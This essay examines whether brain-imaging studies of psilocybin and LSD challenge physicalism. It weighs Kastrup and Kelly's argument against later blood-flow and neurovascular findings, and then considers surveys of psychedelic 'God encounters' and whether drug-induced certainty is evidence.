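The philosopher Bernardo Kastrup and Edward Kelly, who studies altered states at the University of Virginia, set out the case from brain scans in Scientific American's *Misreporting and Confirmation Bias in Psychedelic Research*. Their target is physicalism, which they describe as the view that brain activity is, or somehow generates, the mind. In outline, they argue:

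1. If brain activity produces experience, richer experience should go with more activity.
2. Psychedelics make experience far richer but reduce brain activity.
3. So psychedelics give us a reason to doubt that brain activity produces experience.

They support the first step with evidence from dreams. Scans show clear bursts of brain activity when a sleeper dreams of something as dull as staring at a statue or clenching a hand, so it would be odd if a much more dramatic experience needed less activity.

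Kastrup and Kelly prefer an older idea, that the brain is a "reducing valve" that limits consciousness to what is useful in everyday life. The writer Aldous Huxley thought that a "mind at large", belonging to no single person, lay beyond the valve. If a drug weakens the valve, experience could increase as brain activity falls. Kastrup and Kelly concede that better measurements might partly close the gap between rich experiences and modest changes in the brain.

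### The 2012 psilocybin study

The second step relies heavily on an experiment by Carhart-Harris, Erritzoe and colleagues (2012), *Neural correlates of the psychedelic state as determined by fMRI studies*. Fifteen volunteers who had used hallucinogens before had two 18-minute scans that measured blood flow in the brain. Six minutes into the first scan, they received an injection of salt water. Six minutes into the second, they received an injection of 2 milligrams of psilocybin, which is about as strong as 15 milligrams by mouth. Five minutes after the psilocybin, they rated the intensity of its effects at an average of 6.7 out of 10.

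Blood flow fell in many regions and rose in none. The largest drops were in areas that connect many others, such as the thalamus and the front and rear of the cingulate cortex. People whose blood flow fell more at the front of the cingulate cortex reported stronger effects (correlation −0.55). Another 15 volunteers had a different scan, which tracks blood oxygen, and the researchers again saw only decreases.

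The first group always received the placebo before psilocybin, so some of the drop could reflect the time people had already spent in the scanner. The second group received them on different days in a balanced order, so time in the scanner probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The correlation is less certain because, with only 15 people, its true value could be anywhere from almost zero to about −0.8.

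Both kinds of scan measure blood, and researchers infer from it what the neurons are doing. To check whether psilocybin had acted directly on the blood vessels, Carhart-Harris and colleagues asked the second group to hold their breath, which normally increases the signal. The increase was the same with and without the drug. They also acknowledged an earlier study in which psilocybin *raised* the brain's use of glucose, its main fuel, and suggested that the results might differ because the glucose scan averages over a much longer period.

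### The reply, and what later scans showed

Anil Seth, Carhart-Harris and four other researchers replied to Kastrup and Kelly in *What Psychedelic Research Can and Cannot Tell Us about Consciousness*, published in Scientific American. They pointed out that the drop in blood flow had not replicated well, since a later study by the same team found that LSD slightly increased blood flow in the visual cortex. They considered the organisation of brain activity more informative. On psychedelics, they wrote, the usual networks break up, connections across the whole brain increase and signals become more diverse.

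Kastrup and Kelly had called the increase in diversity tiny. Seth and his co-authors replied that statistical significance and effect size matter, not magnitude. This is only a partial answer, because a significant change may still be too small to explain much. Their better reply was that Kastrup and Kelly had compared the increase with the drops seen in sleep and anaesthesia, which researchers had recorded with different equipment, so the sizes are hard to compare.

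Later scans show that Kastrup and Kelly were right that psilocybin reduces blood flow in the brain. Rieser, Gubser and colleagues (2023), in *Psilocybin-induced changes in cerebral blood flow*, compared psilocybin with a placebo in 70 people and found widespread decreases and no increases. Larsen, Lindberg and colleagues, in *Acute psilocybin and ketanserin effects on cerebral blood flow*, scanned 28 people several times as the drug took effect and wore off, and estimated a drop of 11.6 per cent at its peak.

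But LSD increases blood flow. In a thesis that combines several such studies, Larsen reports a rise of 19.3 per cent across the whole brain. LSD experiences are at least as rich as those on psilocybin, so rich experience doesn't require reduced blood flow. The second step of the argument therefore fails as a claim about psychedelics in general.

Even with psilocybin, lower blood flow does not necessarily mean less neural activity. Larsen and colleagues found that psilocybin narrowed the main artery to the brain by 10.5 per cent, which reduces its cross-sectional area by about a fifth. They warn that this could make their method underestimate blood flow. They also mention that caffeine lowers blood flow but raises the brain's energy use, and psilocybin may do the same. That would reconcile the blood-flow scans with the glucose study.

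Experiments on mice support this doubt. In The Transmitter's *Psychedelics muddy fMRI results* (2025), Adam Bauer describes giving mice the psychedelic DOI and measuring neural activity and the blood signal at the same time. In some brain regions, neurons became more active while the blood signal fell. *Psilocybin Prolongs the Neurovascular Coupling Response in Mouse Visual Cortex* reports that psilocybin lengthened blood vessels' response to what the mice saw, although the neurons responded as usual. The breath-holding test could have missed an effect like this because it checked how vessels react to carbon dioxide, not to neurons.

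Some evidence of reduced activity doesn't depend on blood. Carhart-Harris and colleagues cite recordings from rats in which psilocybin weakened electrical activity at many frequencies. However, weaker waves can mean that neurons are firing less in step rather than less often. *Restructuring consciousness* offers another explanation, based on magnetic recordings in people. The drugs seem to excite cells deep in the cortex that mostly inhibit other cells, which reduces activity overall.

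The changes in organisation that Seth and his co-authors emphasised are also less uniform than they suggested. *Molecular, haemodynamic and functional effects of LSD in the human brain* found that LSD decreased connectivity across the brain. Larsen's thesis reports that people with higher blood flow tended to have lower connectivity on both LSD and psilocybin, so changes in the blood vessels may distort this measure too. The thesis also compares psychedelics with the stimulants MDMA and amphetamine on six measures of complexity or entropy, only three of which rose more on psychedelics. No one has yet found a measure of organisation that explains why psychedelic experiences are so rich.

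The first step of Kastrup and Kelly's argument is also weak, so that gap doesn't save the argument. Physicalists don't have to claim that more brain activity means richer experience. In a generalised seizure, for example, huge numbers of neurons fire together and people lose consciousness. Integrated information theory doesn't equate more activity with richer experience either, since it holds that even silent neurons can contribute to experience.

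The comparison with dreams doesn't establish the first step either. The bursts of activity occur in particular areas and are increases relative to the rest of sleep, whereas the psilocybin studies compare the whole brain with an alert waking state. The two findings would conflict only if the areas responsible for a vision became less active as it became richer. Rieser and colleagues found something closer to the reverse, in that people who saw more complex images had a larger increase in one frontal area's *share* of the brain's blood flow, although the correlations were weak and the researchers had tested many.

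Propofol is a problem for the reducing-valve theory because it lowers brain activity far more than psilocybin does, but people on it don't usually describe an expanded mind. Supporters therefore have to specify which reductions in brain activity open the valve, and LSD shows that the criterion can't be total blood flow. Carhart-Harris and colleagues also used Huxley's metaphor, but to describe an ordinary brain process in which highly connected areas normally keep thought within limits. Both versions can explain why ketanserin, which blocks the serotonin 2A receptor, prevents the effects of psilocybin.

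Brain scans of people on psychedelics are weak evidence about whether experience depends on the brain, because these people's brains are very active, and physicalists and their opponents alike expect a drug that changes the brain to change experience. But Seth and his co-authors went too far in calling their findings "entirely irrelevant" to the question. If people had vivid experiences while their brains did nothing at all, that would be strong evidence against physicalism.

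### Why there is experience at all

Yaden, Johnson and colleagues (2021) argue in *Psychedelics and Consciousness* that psychedelics can help to explain what Chalmers calls the "easy problems" of consciousness, such as how attention and perception work, but not the "hard problem" of why any of this comes with experience. For example, when each eye sees a different picture, people see first one and then the other, and psilocybin slows the switching, which a theory of perception should be able to explain.

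Yaden and colleagues give two main reasons for thinking that psychedelics won't solve the hard problem. The first is that nobody can observe anyone else's experience, so researchers who thought they had discovered what produces it could not verify this. The second is that none of the three models they consider of how psychedelics work explains why brain activity feels like anything, though each might explain why people see patterns or lose their sense of self. One model involves relaxed beliefs, another a thalamus that lets too much through to the cortex, and the third a thin sheet of neurons called the claustrum.

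Both reasons apply equally to magnetic pulses, brain injuries and recordings from single neurons. Yaden and colleagues accept this, and describe the limit as one that psychedelics share with other scientific tools. This limit is therefore no reason to think less of psychedelic research than of other research on consciousness.

The second reason is the better one. Scientists often accept explanations involving things they can't observe directly, such as the Earth's core, because those explanations account for what they can observe. The privacy of experience makes a theory hard to test but doesn't show that the theory can't explain anything. The second reason depends on there being a hard problem, and Yaden and colleagues mention that some philosophers, including Dennett, deny this. If these philosophers are right, a full account of perception, attention and the self would leave nothing to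 explain, and psychedelics could contribute to that account like any other tool.

Psychedelics and anaesthetics differ in how much they can show about *when* a person has any experience, a question that lies between the easy problems of consciousness and the hard one. Psychedelics at ordinary doses reveal little about this because people stay conscious throughout. Anaesthetics are more useful because they may remove experience and then let it return. But knowing exactly when experience stops would still not explain why it exists.

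### Experiences that feel more real than everyday life

Many people come to doubt physicalism because they believe they have met something beyond the physical world, and the meeting felt too real to dismiss. *Survey of subjective "God encounter experiences"* (Griffiths, Hurwitz and colleagues, 2019) collected accounts from 4,285 people who felt they had encountered God, a higher power, ultimate reality or a messenger such as an angel. Of these, 3,476 had taken psilocybin, LSD, DMT or ayahuasca, a drink that contains DMT, and 809 had taken no drug.

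The drug group gave an average rating of 76.5 out of 100 for how far the encounter was "more real than everyday normal consciousness", and the others gave 72.7. About two-thirds of the drug group believed that what they had met still existed afterwards. In the survey as a whole, more than two-thirds of those who had been atheists no longer called themselves atheists.

These figures can't show how often psychedelics change people's beliefs, because the researchers advertised for people who had already had an encounter. Someone who took LSD, saw patterns and remained an atheist had no reason to take part. The encounters had also happened 11 years earlier on average, and people may misremember what they used to believe.

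The two groups described what they had met in similar ways, usually as conscious, intelligent and benevolent, but they differed in what they called it. The drug group most often chose "Ultimate Reality" (55 per cent) and the other group "God" (41 per cent). The similar descriptions are weak evidence that both groups had met the same thing, because the people in them had similar brains, had probably heard many of the same religious ideas and chose from the same list of qualities.

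### Whether psychedelics change what people believe

In a 2022 survey, Sandeep Nayak and Roland Griffiths asked about a broader belief, which things are conscious. According to Closer to Truth's *Psychedelic Theories of Consciousness*, people attributed consciousness to more things, both living and non-living, after a single belief-changing psychedelic experience. This survey has the same weakness, because everyone in it had already reported a change of belief.

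It is better to question people before they take the drug, as Nayak and colleagues did in a 2024 study of people planning to take psilocybin. Afterwards, the participants attributed minds to more things, but few moved between atheism and belief. Views such as dualism, which holds that mind and matter are separate, changed little or not at all. The dramatic conversions in the earlier survey therefore seem to be uncommon among people who take psilocybin. The study had no comparison group, so even the increase in attributing minds could come partly from expectation, or from the company people kept during and after the trip.

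Yaden and colleagues also mention a survey of philosophy professors that is evidence against a large effect. Professors who had used psychedelics were no more likely than others to reject materialism. They may hold firmer views on the question than most people, so we can't assume the same is true of anyone else. Still, the survey shows that people can have these experiences and interpret them in physical terms.

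### When certainty is evidence

A change of belief might still be a discovery, but Yaden and colleagues warn that insights on psychedelics may be false, and that nobody knows what proportion are. Research on sober people shows that a feeling of insight about one thing can make people more likely to believe another. In *The dark side of Eureka* (2020), Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues showed 300 people factual statements, some of which contained a scrambled word. People who unscrambled the word rated the statement as more likely to be true, even when it was false, and especially if they had an "Aha!" feeling when they solved it.

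A psychedelic might cause similar errors by producing the feeling of truth directly, much as psilocybin and 2C-B made new pictures feel familiar. LSD also seems to make people more suggestible, so the idea that feels true may come from a guide, a book or the music.

Certainty is evidence only if people feel it more often about true ideas than false ones. Suppose that when sober, someone feels certain about 90 per cent of the true ideas that occur to them and 20 per cent of the false ones. If an idea has an even chance of being true, their certainty raises that chance to 82 per cent. On a drug, suppose they feel certain about 95 per cent of true ideas and 90 per cent of false ones. Their certainty feels the same, but it now raises the chance only to 51 per cent. They can't discover this by examining the feeling, so they need some other way to find out which of their ideas were true.

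Some insights people have on psychedelics can be checked afterwards. A man who realises on psilocybin that he has been avoiding his brother can look at how often he has called him. There is no comparable check for a woman who becomes certain that all matter is conscious. Her belief may be true, but her experience on the drug is very little reason to think so.

Closer to Truth's article compares psychedelic visions to seeing stars after a blow to the head, since both result from a physical change in the brain. But ordinary sight also results from physical changes in the brain, and we trust it because we can touch what we see, ask other people about it and predict what we will see next. In the same article, the philosopher Peter Sjöstedt-Hughes argues that we can't call these visions hallucinations until we know what is real. He is right that a physical cause doesn't make a vision false, but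 uncertainty about the nature of reality doesn't make any particular vision more likely to be true.

Some claims from these encounters could be tested. In the survey by Griffiths and colleagues, 24 per cent of the drug group said they had acquired predictions about the future. People could write such predictions down at the time, and judges who didn't know their source could compare them with predictions from sober people. An unusually high success rate would be evidence that the drug users had learned something they could not have known in an ordinary way.
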